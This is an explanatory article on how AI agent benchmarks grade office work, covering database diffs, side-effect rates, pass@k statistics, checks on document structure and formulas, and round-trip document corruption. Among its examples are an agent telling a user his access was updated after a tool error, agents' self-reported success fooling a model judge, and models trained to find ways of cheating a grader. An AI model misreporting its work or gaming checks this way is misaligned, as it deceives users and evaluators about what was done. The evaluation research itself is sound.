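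None of these methods detects a change that the agent makes and then reverses, and none of them checks the final message. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) warns that a single verdict on the state can fail to distinguish an agent that completes the whole workflow from one that gets the records right but never returns the result the user needed.

A mistake in the reference affects all three. In one task in the original WorkBench, the answer key moved a meeting so that it ended at 18:30, although the instructions ruled out meetings after 18:00. An agent that correctly refused would fail. Ten email tasks displayed line breaks as the characters "\n", while the answer key contained real line breaks, so an agent that copied the text exactly also failed. Styles and Miller estimate that their corrections to wording, answers and grading affect about 14% of the tasks.

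The difference between a hash and a diff is smaller than it may seem. By Yao and colleagues' definition, the final database in τ-bench must be identical to the expected one. That comparison would catch changes to unrelated records, although Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench misses them because it checks only the target state. The main advantage of the diff is that its author can describe the permitted changes instead of fixing the value of every field.

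Pysklo and colleagues' results also show how much partial credit can alter a ranking. They tested nine models, all now well behind the frontier. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same partial-credit scores, 74.9 and 73.8 out of 100, but Gemini completed 67% of the tasks in full and Grok only 52%.

### The register and the queue

Suppose the agreement in the contract task is contract 118 in the company's register. The agent should change the contract's notice period and move its case to another queue, leaving everything else in the register and the queues unchanged.

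Two field assertions cover the required work: contract 118 has a notice period of 60 days, and its case is in the legal queue. The agent might search for the supplier by part of its name and find both contract 118 and contract 181, which belongs to another supplier with a similar name. It then updates both contracts.

| Record | Before the run | Required | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 118, notice period | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
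| Case for contract 118, queue | Purchasing | Legal | Legal |
| Contract 181, notice period | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |

Both assertions hold, so the run passes. But staff who rely on the register may now try to end contract 181 with 60 days' notice when it requires 90, and that mistake could be expensive.

The full diff contains three updated rows. The author's assertions cover the first two, but none covers the change to contract 181, so `clean` is 0 and the run fails. Comparing database hashes would also fail the run. An evaluator who uses field assertions could add one requiring contract 181 to stay at 90 days, but would need a similar assertion for every other contract an agent might plausibly change.

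The diff can also fail a correct run. If the company's software adds a line to an activity log whenever someone moves a case, every correct run will add a row to that log. Unless the task author lists the log entry as an expected change or excludes that table from the diff, no agent can pass. It is therefore a good idea to run a known correct solution through the grader before testing any agents.

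The choice of check matters more when several end states are acceptable. Suppose the company has two legal queues and its policy allows either. If the evaluator stores only one reference hash, an agent that picks the other queue will fail. The evaluator could store a hash for each acceptable state, but the number grows quickly. If the agent may also choose any of three priority levels, six hashes are needed. Field assertions need only two lists of permitted values, one for queues and one for priorities. The same lists could go into the conditions of a diff, which would still detect unwanted changes to other contracts.

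Evaluators can also avoid the problem by choosing tasks with one right answer. The ThinkingBox researchers accepted only tasks with a single golden state and left out workflows with several defensible resolutions. This makes the verdicts more reliable but excludes much of the work for which a company would want judgement.

The checks so far cover only the register and the queues, so an agent could pass them all without opening the Word file.

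### How WorkBench and AutomationBench count unwanted changes

In WorkBench, a run has a side effect if the agent changes the databases and the result does not exactly match the correct outcome. This includes incomplete changes, such as canceling only two of the three meetings a user wanted to cancel, as well as changes the task did not ask for. A run that fails without changing any data has no side effect.

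The definition also gives every unwanted change the same weight, even though an extra chart is only a nuisance and an email to the wrong person can't be taken back. In 2024, GPT-4 caused side effects in 54% of website-statistics tasks, often because it plotted the wrong period, and in 6% of email tasks.

Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4 caused side effects in 26% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5 did so in only 1.9%. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks (2.3%), and about 13 of those failures had side effects. For GPT-4 in 2024, the share was a little under half. Sixteen failures are too few for a precise estimate, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had side effects in well over half of their failures. Styles and Miller's own figures therefore point against their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. A user of these agents will see far fewer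 failures than in 2024, but a failed run may still have changed the records.

In AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans check for side effects with negative assertions, which are conditions that must not occur. A run fails if any of them occurs, but the benchmark doesn't report a separate rate of side effects. The assertions are meant to stop a "shotgun approach", such as emailing everyone in the company to make sure the right person gets the message. Shepard and Salimans also trained models against the grader to find ways of cheating it, then used what they learned to strengthen it. *Occamy-1.0*, a 2026 paper on another model, describes a later version of the benchmark that removes credit for doing nothing.

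The task with the clashing meetings has five conditions that must hold and six that must not occur. The first five cover the rescheduled Zoom meeting and the Slack summary. The other six rule out changing any of three other Zoom meetings, marking the calendar event that keeps its time as rescheduled, altering an event whose description contains a misleading time, and posting in the general channel.

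These precautions are sensible, but they cover only mistakes that somebody anticipated. The calendar in the published example also contains a 9:00 team meeting that none of the listed conditions covers, so an agent could rename or delete it and still pass. Similarly, the conditions for the Slack summary require the name of the winning meeting and both ID numbers, so a message that included all of these but announced the wrong winner would pass. A full diff would catch the altered meeting, but not the misleading message unless someone wrote a stricter condition for the text.

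### Results on ThinkingBox-Bench

ThinkingBox-Bench has 507 tasks set in five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's support desk. Microsoft's first results covered 12 models, each run 20 times per task. GPT-5.4 came first with a pass@1 of 65.36%, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 4.66%.

GPT-5.4's pass@20 was 91.12% and its pass^20 was 25.25%. With exactly 20 runs per task, both follow from simple counts. GPT-5.4 never passed 45 of the tasks and passed 128 of them every time, so

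pass@20 = (507 − 45) / 507 = 462 / 507 = 91.12%

pass^20 = 128 / 507 = 25.25%.

GPT-5.4 passed some runs and failed others on each of the remaining 334 tasks. Of its 6,628 successful runs, 2,560 came from the 128 dependable tasks. The other 4,068 came from 6,680 runs on the mixed tasks, a success rate of 61%. So for about two thirds of the benchmark, a single successful run would be poor evidence that the agent would succeed the next time.

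The updated paper has results for 18 models, including several newer ones. The last two columns of this table use the same counting method.

| Model | Pass@1 | Never passed | Always passed | Pass@20 | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 241 | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 128 | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 67 | 82 | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 231 | 71.0% | 45.6% |
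| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 68 | 93.9% | 13.4% |

The paper itself gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.62% because it uses a different estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs contributes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, whereas it contributes zero under the counting method. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate is biased, but they prefer it because it can still distinguish between models that rarely succeed on every run.

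Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same pass@1, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed in every run and more than twice as many that it failed in every run. GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern to Opus 5. Its average is lower than GPT-5.4's, but it had far more tasks that it passed in every run.

One possible reason some models never passed so many tasks is that a consistent agent may keep choosing a sensible resolution that differs from the golden state. Kimi K3 failed every run on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never passed, which shows that most of those tasks are possible. The test conditions may also have lowered some models' scores, since the researchers used a medium reasoning setting and limited most models to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) per response. They also counted system errors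 as failed runs, whereas the Hugging Face adapter reports those separately.

ThinkingBox-Bench separates models that score similarly on simpler work. Eight models scored between 91% and 95% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, without a tool for running code. The same eight scored between 19% and 67% on ThinkingBox-Bench.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

The researchers examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, out of 121,680 runs in total, to see how many a weaker grader would have wrongly accepted. In 81% of the failures, the agent had called at least one tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. A grader that checked only for those two signs would have accepted 64,586 failed runs, more than half of all runs. Even if it had also rejected runs whose last tool result contained an explicit error, it would have accepted 67% of the failures.

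The comparison with the golden state found a wrong field value in 78% of the failed runs, an extra record or change in 43%, and a missing one in 25%. Many runs had more than one of these faults, so the figures don't show how many failed only because of an extra change, the kind of failure field assertions miss.

A separate analysis sorted each failed run into one category. The percentages are averages, first across the 12 models in Microsoft's original results and then across 14 in the updated paper.

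| Category | First results | Updated results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool problem without recovery | 77.5% | 79.9% | The agent tried to upgrade an employee's access, got an error, and told him it had updated his access |
| Wrong change | 12.1% | 10.3% | The agent gave a customer a third payment extension in a year, when the limit was two |
| Incomplete or contradictory reply | 7.9% | 7.0% | The agent ended with a sentence fragment after marking an unresolved delivery problem as solved |
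| No change attempted | 2.5% | 2.9% | The agent looked up a ticket for a missing package but did not put it on hold, as company policy required |

These categories give limited information about why runs failed, because a run often fits several of them and the researchers assigned it to the first that applied, starting with tool problems. The 77.5% is therefore the share of failures that contained an unresolved tool problem, whatever else went wrong.

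Microsoft also writes that only 7.9% of failed runs fail because of the final response. This is misleading, as the example in the table shows. That run comes from the online shop, where no task grades the final message. It failed because the ticket should have stayed on hold, and a better reply would not have changed the result.

In the missing-package example, the customer asked only for an update on the ticket. The agent found the right ticket and described its status accurately, and the customer replied that this solved the problem. The failure was visible only in the ticket's status field, which was still set to "open".

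## How is a revised document, spreadsheet or slide deck checked?

In the contract register, the notice period is a single field that a program can read directly. The Word file is harder to check. Suppose it gives the notice period in clause 14.2, in a summary table on the first page, and in a schedule at the back that lists the steps for ending the contract. Other clauses refer to clause 14.2 by number. The contract also allows 30 days to pay each invoice, and that figure must not change.

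Scoring a revised document by how closely its extracted text matches a corrected version would be misleading. If an agent has to change only three words in a 6,000-word contract, an untouched file would match the corrected version in 5,997 words, or 99.95%. An agent that made all three changes but also reworded clause 14.2, replacing 40 words without altering its meaning, would score 99.3%, lower than the untouched file.

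Extracted text also leaves out much of what makes an office file useful. A modern Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed folder of structured data that holds text, styles, formulas, links between passages and layout settings. Two files can contain the same words but behave very differently when someone edits them. For example, Word can build a table of contents from paragraphs that have a heading style, so it will leave out a heading that an agent only made large and bold.

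### Five layers

Evaluators can get closer to what a colleague needs by checking a file in layers.

| Layer | What a program can test | What may need a judge |
|---|---|---|
| The file exists and opens | Name, location, format, whether software can read it | Whether a partly garbled file is still usable |
| Native structure survives | Heading styles, formulas, cross-reference targets, tracked changes | Whether an unusual but workable structure is acceptable |
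| The requested content is right | Exact figures, dates and required words | Whether a reworded passage means the same thing |
| The rendered page looks right | Page count, positions, sizes, colours | Whether the layout is clear and tidy |
| The rest is unchanged | Differences between the old and new files | Whether an extra change was a reasonable consequence of the edit |

### A file that opens

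A program can confirm that the agent saved a file under the right name and in the right format, and that ordinary software can open it. Zhou and colleagues apply 219 such usability checks across their 100 office tasks. These cover whether the file opens, whether its layout is badly corrupted, and whether a person can still edit it. One failed check reduces the score for the whole task to zero. An agent that returned the contract as a set of page images would probably score zero, even if every page was correct.

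Passing this layer doesn't show that any work took place, because an untouched contract also opens.

### Native structure

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 210 editing tasks for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, ranging from a single edit to jobs that draw on several documents. The files are synthetic, but many of the tasks follow requests that people had posted online. Each task has its own program that inspects the file's internal structure, looks for required text, and confirms that certain other parts are intact. The agent passes a task only if every check succeeds.

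The structural checks catch edits that only look right on screen. In one PowerPoint task, the program searches for a real table object with the expected headings and cells, because an agent can arrange text boxes to look like a table. A colleague couldn't later add a table row to those text boxes. In Word tasks the program identifies headings by their style, and in PDF tasks it checks the bookmarks as well as the page order.

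An edit can also break the structure without any visible sign. Word's cross-references usually point to a hidden bookmark in the target paragraph. If the agent deletes clause 14.2 and inserts a new paragraph in its place, the bookmark disappears and the references lose their target. Clauses that cite the old one still show "clause 14.2", because Word stores the text that each reference last displayed. An error message appears only when somebody updates the references, perhaps just before printing the contract. Neither a text comparison nor a picture of the page would reveal the fault, but a short program can check that every reference has a target.

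Word records a tracked edit as a deletion and an insertion, and both stay in the file until someone accepts or rejects the change. A program that reads all the stored text will find both "30 days" and "60 days" in clause 14.2, and may fail a correct edit because the old figure is still there. The evaluator should decide whether the task calls for tracked changes, then check the text as it would read with the changes accepted.

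### Values and formulas

When a task has one right value, such as 60 days, a program can check the content exactly. For free text, Jiang and colleagues look for key words. This lets the agent choose its own phrasing, but only a person or a model judge can confirm what a sentence means.

Spreadsheets seem easier to check because so many cells hold numbers. The original *SpreadsheetBench* consisted mainly of small tasks, such as extracting part of a text string into cells B3 to B14. Shortcut's *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025) contains 400 of those tasks, validated by people for automatic grading. By then, according to Shortcut, the best score on the original had risen from 20% to 68.9% in a year.

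The current version, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), has 321 tasks written by finance professionals. On average, a workbook has about 12 sheets and the agent must change about 594 cells. Some tasks ask the agent to complete a financial model or template, and others to repair errors or draw charts. Except for charts, the grader compares the finished workbook with a reference workbook and reports two measures. "Modification" is the average share of the required cells whose computed values match. "Accuracy" is the share of tasks in which every cell matches, including cells the agent was not supposed to change.

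Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, scored 77.2% on modification and 34.9% on accuracy. The accuracy figure includes 24 chart tasks, which have no modification score. Without them, accuracy was 32.7% (97 of 297 tasks). The gap exists partly because an agent can get 590 out of 594 cells right and still fail the task. The gap was widest for financial models, where Opus 4.6 got 90% of the required cells right but only 34% of the workbooks.

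A workbook can also be broken even when its values match the expected ones. Suppose cell I3 should add up the maintenance costs, which come to 9,125. A comparison of computed values would pass the cell whether the agent wrote a formula or typed in 9125. If someone later corrects a maintenance invoice from 1,000 to 1,300, the formula will give 9,425, but the typed-in number will stay at 9,125.

The cell and the total come from a real task in DocOps, where the checking program rejects a typed-in number. The program requires a suitable formula, such as one that uses Excel's SUMIF function, and recomputes the total from the data in the workbook. An evaluator could also change an input in the finished file, recalculate, and check that the total updates correctly. Requiring the same formula as the reference would be too strict because many formulas give the correct total.

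Comparing values alone also can't show whether an agent has made certain repairs. One of the ten kinds of error that agents must fix in *SpreadsheetBench 2* is a number typed into a formula that should refer to an input cell. If the number matches the cell's current value, replacing it with a reference improves the workbook without changing any computed value.

### The rendered page

Some faults appear only when software draws the page, such as a table that runs off the edge or a label that covers a number. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses both programs and models to look for them. It has 120 editing tasks on 12 PowerPoint decks, each with a tree of criteria for every task. Some checks read the file directly, such as one that tests whether the agent has rotated an image by 45 degrees, give or take two. For others, a vision model (a language model that can also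 interpret images) compares pictures of a slide before and after the edit, for example to check whether yellow text now has blue highlighting. A still picture doesn't show animations or transitions, so the grading software reads those from the file.

In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, a vision model grades all the charts against checklists. The checklist for one chart of company valuations has 24 items, including where the axis starts, the colour of each bar, and the numbers on the labels.

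The verdict can also depend on the software that opens the file. In one task, the agent had to draw a sunburst chart, which its Excel libraries did not support, so it wrote the chart's internal code by hand. The grader reported that the workbook contained no chart objects, and the agent failed. The researchers treat this as the agent's mistake, but the message alone doesn't show whether the chart was faulty or the grader's software could not read it. Opening the workbook in Excel would help settle this.

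### Parts that should not change

An evaluator can either list specific things to protect or compare everything in the original and revised files, as with a database. Zhou and colleagues list likely kinds of damage for each task, such as missing sections, disrupted layouts and inconsistent formatting. Gandhi and colleagues wrote a tool that compares the original slide deck with the revised one and lists which slides the agent changed, added or removed.

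An unwanted change can be as small as a dropped minus sign. In one debugging task in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the agent had to correct the font colours in a financial model. One cell needed only a blue font, but the agent changed its value from −0.3 to 0.3.

A full comparison has to allow for other changes that follow from a correct edit. Changing one input in a workbook should change every cell that depends on it. Lengthening a clause in a contract pushes down the text below it, so later pages may look different even though their wording is the same.

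Pan and Wang (2026) point out in *DRAFT-Bench* that unchanged pixels can mean either successful preservation or a missing edit. They tested two agents on design work such as packaging and product images. In one task, the client wanted a mark moved, but GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, returned a preview identical to the source file. A check for unwanted changes would have passed this preview even though the requested edit was missing. The agent had left the mark in place deliberately, explaining that something already occupied the target area.

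An evaluator has to specify which parts of the file should change and which should not, because an unchanged part could be correctly preserved or missing an edit. In the contract, the payment terms should look exactly as they did before, but if the summary table is unchanged, the first page still gives the old 30-day notice period.

Pan and Wang separate three kinds of evidence. Structural evidence covers the presence, format and dimensions of the files. Semantic evidence shows whether the requested changes are there and the protected parts are intact. Workflow evidence shows whether an output is final, an intermediate draft, or waiting for the client's decision.

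All 60 scored runs in the main set of tasks received full structural credit, but a model judge found at least one violated requirement in 13 of Astra's 32 runs and in 5 of the 28 scored runs by Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. Experts did not confirm these violations, and four more Claude runs timed out without a score, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the two agents. They do suggest that a structural check alone would have passed a lot of unsatisfactory work.

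### Scoring three versions of the contract

Suppose three agents attempt the Word part of the contract task. The first writes a correct replacement paragraph in the chat but doesn't edit the file. The second changes clause 14.2 but not the summary table or the schedule. The third updates all three places but breaks the cross-references to clause 14.2.

None of the three files is ready to use. An all-or-nothing grader would fail them all, but many evaluators also want to know how much of the task an agent completed, and they can award partial credit in several ways.

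Zhou and colleagues award 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement, depending on how much time and skill it takes, and deduct 1, 3 or 5 points for damage, depending on how hard it is to repair. The score for a task is

score = U × max(0, P) / M,

where U is 1 if the file passes every usability check and 0 otherwise, P is the total number of points after deductions, and M is the maximum number of points. If each of the three places in the contract is worth one point, the second agent gets 1/3. The third agent's score depends on the penalty for the broken references. With a deduction of 1 it gets (3 − 1)/3, or 67%, and with a deduction of 3 it gets nothing.

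Gandhi and colleagues divide the checks into critical ones, which cover the core of the task, and non-critical ones, which cover matters such as style and unnecessary changes. Where a task has both,

score = max(0, c − 0.3 × (1 − n)),

where c is the average result of the critical checks and n is the average of the non-critical ones. Non-critical faults can therefore cost at most 30 percentage points. If the three places are critical and the cross-references are the only non-critical check, the third agent gets 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0), or 70%.

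| Scoring method | Paragraph in chat only | One place changed | Three places changed, references broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass, as in DocOps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of required changes made, like the modification score in *SpreadsheetBench 2* | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Points and penalties from Zhou and colleagues, deduction of 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| The same method, deduction of 3 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
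| Critical and non-critical checks from Gandhi and colleagues | 0% | 33% | 70% |

The methods give the same score to the agent that only replied in the chat, but their scores for the file with broken references range from 0% to 100%. The half-edited contract gets either zero or a third of the marks, although it now contradicts itself.

The choice of critical checks can change the scores in unexpected ways, even giving credit to an untouched file. If the evaluator marked the cross-references as critical too, no non-critical checks would remain, and the method would take a plain average of all four. The file with broken references would rise to 75%, and the untouched file would get 25% because its references still work. Gandhi and colleagues want an agent that makes no progress to score zero, so in their method a check that the original file already passes should not be critical.

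### Results and common failures

The four benchmarks differ too much in their tasks and scoring for their scores to be compared directly. The models tested are also less capable than the best models of late 2026.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best agent tested | Its score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocOps | 210 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 67.1% of tasks passed | – |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 100 | GLM-5.2 | 17.9 points out of 100 | 27.8 |
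| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | 321 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% accuracy | – |
| PPT-Eval | 120 | Claude Opus 4.5, editing files with code | 62% of tasks passed | 80% |

The human score of 27.8 in OmegaUse-OfficeVal is low even though it uses the best-scoring file from at least two junior office workers per task, and experts had checked the workers' files and sent back any that fell short. The program still gave the best human file a zero in 29% of the tasks, either because it failed a usability check or because penalties canceled all the credit. Either the experts missed serious faults, which is possible because they did not verify every detail, or the program scores more strictly than a typical user would. The agent's score of 17.9 therefore doesn't mean that about 18% of its files were usable.

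Longer tasks in DocOps were much harder. GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single-edit tasks but 23.7% of those that drew on several documents, averaged across all the harnesses tested with it. The size of the drop also depended on the file format. Across all models, the pass rate for Excel fell from 43% on tasks that combined a few edits to 6% on longer workflows in a single file, while the rate for PDF fell from 39% to 23%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the links within a workbook, where one wrong reference can spread errors through many sheets. The pages of a PDF are more independent.

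Jiang and colleagues describe three main types of failure. Most commonly, agents accepted a plausible result without checking how it worked, such as a column of reasonable numbers with no formulas behind them. Agents also lost track of the document during long jobs, and left outdated pages in a PDF or put sheets in the wrong order. In other cases, an agent's local edit damaged the file's styles, formulas, tables or bookmarks.

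In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, an automated analysis of Claude Opus 4.6's failed runs found that its most common errors were inspecting the workbook too little and editing the wrong cells. In a banking workbook, the model wrote formulas from general financial knowledge without checking where the figures were, and got 3 of 73 cells right. It also broke other formulas by filling in cells that had to stay empty. In another workbook, it found all three double-counting errors but fixed only two, because it wrongly treated the third as a judgement call. Its modification score for that task was still 90%.

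Agents' scores depended heavily on how they edited files. GPT-5.5 passed 64.8% of the DocOps tasks when it could write and run its own scripts in Codex, but 13.8% when it was limited to a fixed set of document tools and a small number of steps. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap with Kimi K2.6, which scored 14.4 points when it edited files with code and 0.8 when it could only operate the applications on screen.

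In PPT-Eval, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 62% of the tasks with code and 45% through PowerPoint's screen interface. On the 30 hardest tasks, it completed 30% with code and 35% on screen, a difference well within the variation between runs, but code led 61% to 48% when partial credit was counted. The screen interface also gave agents access to features that the code libraries handled badly, such as SmartArt diagrams.

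### Errors in the checks

A checking program can pass incorrect work or fail correct work. Jiang and colleagues had a doctoral student in computer science review 128 of their programs' verdicts, and the student agreed with 122. Of the other six, three were false passes and three were false failures. In one false pass, the agent had put the slides in the right order but had also changed the dimensions of the whole presentation, which no check covered. In one false failure, the agent had correctly removed a blank page, but the program checked for a particular way of storing the page break.

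The researchers also took 36 correct files and damaged each in five different ways. The programs caught 174 of the 180 faults, or 96.7%. However, 72 of the 180 were deleted or unreadable files, which are easy to detect. The programs caught 94.4% of the other 108, which involved wrong content, broken structure or damage to protected parts.

Gandhi and colleagues tested their partial scores on slide decks that people had prepared at known stages of completion. The scoring software correctly classified every deck with no progress and 89% of the finished ones, but only 62% of the mostly finished decks and 44% of the less complete ones. Some of the errors came from the vision model, which in one case misidentified a farmer emoji as a king. Because of these error rates, a partial score from this method is more useful when averaged over many tasks than for judging a single file.

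A vision model produced the published scores for the charts in *SpreadsheetBench 2*. When people with finance experience reviewed 806 individual decisions about Claude Opus 4.6's charts, the vision model agreed with them 91% of the time, and a majority vote of three models agreed 94.5%.

An agent's account of its own work can mislead a judge, as with the closing messages in Advani's study. Pan and Wang describe an earlier test in which evaluators deleted an agent's output files but kept its own records of success. A model judge with access to tools still gave the work 5 out of 5. A replacement judge, which received only the actual files and facts that the evaluators had collected independently, gave it 0 out of 5.

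## How is damage from repeated editing measured?

A contract or ledger may go through dozens of edits in a year, and an error introduced in one edit is still there when the next begins. To check every stage, an evaluator would normally need a correct version of the file for each one, which takes a specialist time to prepare. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by using edits that have an exact reverse. A language model makes a change and is then instructed to make the opposite change, and a program compares the result with the original. If the model makes both edits perfectly, the two files are the same.

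The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of work document, including Python code, accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and textile patterns. It has 310 work environments, each built around a real document from the internet, and 2,125 pairs of edits.

### The round trip

One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into files by expense category, and the backward instruction is to merge those files into one, in date order. The model gets each instruction in a fresh session, so during the merge it has the category files but not the original ledger. Other edits to the same ledger convert the amounts to euros, split the entries by who was reimbursed, or rewrite everything in another accounting format.

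Some ordinary edits destroy information. For example, after a model rearranges the sections of a report, the new file doesn't show their original order. In such cases, the forward instruction also requires the model to save the original order in a separate file so that the edit can be reversed.

The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The reconstruction score after k interactions is

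RS@k = sim(s₀, s_{k/2}),

where s₀ is the original document, s_{k/2} is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity score from 0 to 1, usually given as a percentage. RS@20 therefore compares the original ledger with whatever remains after ten round trips. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs come up more than once.

The models had no tools in this experiment. They received the files as text and wrote out the edited files in full. Each document was 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, related documents that the edit did not require. For the ledger, these included the organisation's reimbursement policy.

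### Scoring the reconstruction

For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a parser, a program that turns the text into structured data. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients with their quantities and units, the cooking steps, and the tips. The similarity score is then

sim = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips.

Suppose a reconstructed recipe scores 0.9 for its ingredients, 1 for its steps and 0.5 for its tips. Its similarity to the original is (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.86. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g or reordering the ingredients doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it sharply.

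Laban and colleagues tested the parsers by deleting parts of documents. If K of a document's N blocks are missing, the score must be no higher than 1 − K/N. A score of 75 therefore doesn't mean exactly a quarter of the content is wrong, even though the paper's abstract describes the result as 25% of document content. A recipe missing all its tips loses 20 points, however short the tips were.

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so the researchers checked whether a general-purpose measure would have done as well. They compared the parsers' scores on 9,851 reconstructions with scores from several other methods, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the documents in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. A GPT-5.4 judge agreed most closely with the parsers, with a correlation of 0.63. On harder cases, where the reconstruction was within 20% of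 the original's length, its correlation fell to 0.47. Methods that compare characters or word sequences reached about 0.40 on those cases.

Character and word comparisons penalised rewording that kept the meaning, while the model judges tended to be too generous to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. For example, a recipe with four times as much butter looks almost the same as the correct one.

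This comparison treats the parsers as correct, so some of the disagreement may come from parser errors. While building the benchmark, the researchers inspected round trips that scored below 0.1, looking for good outputs that a parser had rejected over minor formatting differences. They fixed the errors they found but acknowledge that others probably remain.

### Results after 20 interactions

All 19 models damaged the documents, lowering the score by half on average. The table shows six of the models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

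| Model | RS@2 | RS@10 | RS@20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

A short test would have missed some large differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but Kimi K2.5 was nearly 16 points ahead by the end.

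Critical failures caused most of the damage, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. They account for 86% of Gemini's losses, or about 19 points when averaged over all runs. Only 38% of the runs had such a failure, so those runs must have lost about 50 points each to critical failures (19.2 / 0.381). Gemini's smaller errors together took off about three points per run. Its score of 80.9 therefore combines many documents that came through nearly intact with a smaller number that lost about half their score. For a user, this is worse than gradual decline in one respect, because finding no errors in the first few edits gives little assurance about the next one.

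The uneven damage may also help explain why losses slow down. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining score in every round trip, it would have finished at about 56, but it finished at 71.5. Fragile documents probably fail early, while sturdier ones keep the average up. Repeated edits also contribute to the slowdown. In a separate test with one environment from each of 50 domains, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1 when it made and reversed the same edit ten times, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. Losses still continued in longer runs, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 over 100 interactions.

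Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from wrong content by counting elements such as ledger entries. If n_ref is the number of elements in the original, n_gen the number in the reconstruction and s the score, then

coverage = min(n_gen / n_ref, 1), deletion = 1 − coverage, and corruption = coverage − s.

For example, if a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 0.80, deletion accounts for 5 points of the 20-point loss and corruption for the other 15. Deletion made up 70–73% of the damage by the weakest models but only 22–27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. A user may notice that a file is shorter but can easily miss an altered figure. The method is slightly biased towards corruption, because when a model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same and the whole loss is counted as corruption.

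### Python and other kinds of document

The researchers call a model "ready" for a kind of document if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only one of the 52 domains in which most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in 11 domains.

The researchers examined single round trips by GPT-5.2 to see what made documents hard to edit. Repetitive files, such as lists of chemical records, survived better than ordinary prose. Average scores ranged from 97.3 in science and engineering to 89.9 for everyday documents. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging it, were harder than local changes to words. Average scores fell from 94.0 for tasks that required one kind of operation to 82.6 for those that required five. The individual correlations behind these findings were weak and come from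 one model, so they are a poor guide to how any particular file will fare.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

To test the effect of document size, Laban and colleagues cut each of five long documents down to several lengths and used the same edits at every length. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Every additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten.

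The researchers say that the effects of document size and interaction length multiply. Their figures don't fully support this, because ten times as many round trips made the effect of size only about five times as large. The results are also noisy, with five documents at each size. For example, after one round trip, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token ones.

Distractor files did little harm at first but more over time. Removing them changed the scores of four GPT models by between −0.8 and +3.3 points after one round trip, and raised them by 2.8 to 8.4 points after ten. Without the extra files, GPT-5.4 scored 77.8 after ten round trips. An agent that collects every vaguely relevant document before it starts may therefore do damage that would hardly show up in a short test.

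### The effect of tools

An agent normally has tools that could let it edit a document without retyping the whole thing. The researchers built a simple harness in which a model could read, write and delete files, run Python code, and signal that it had finished. The table shows the results for the four models they tested with it.

| Model | RS@20 without tools | RS@20 with tools | Edits made by running code only |
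|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% |

Every model did worse with tools, by about six points on average, even though models with tools could leave the distractor files unopened. Laban and colleagues suggest that the extra text from tool calls made the work harder, and note that their tasks require understanding the document as well as computing.

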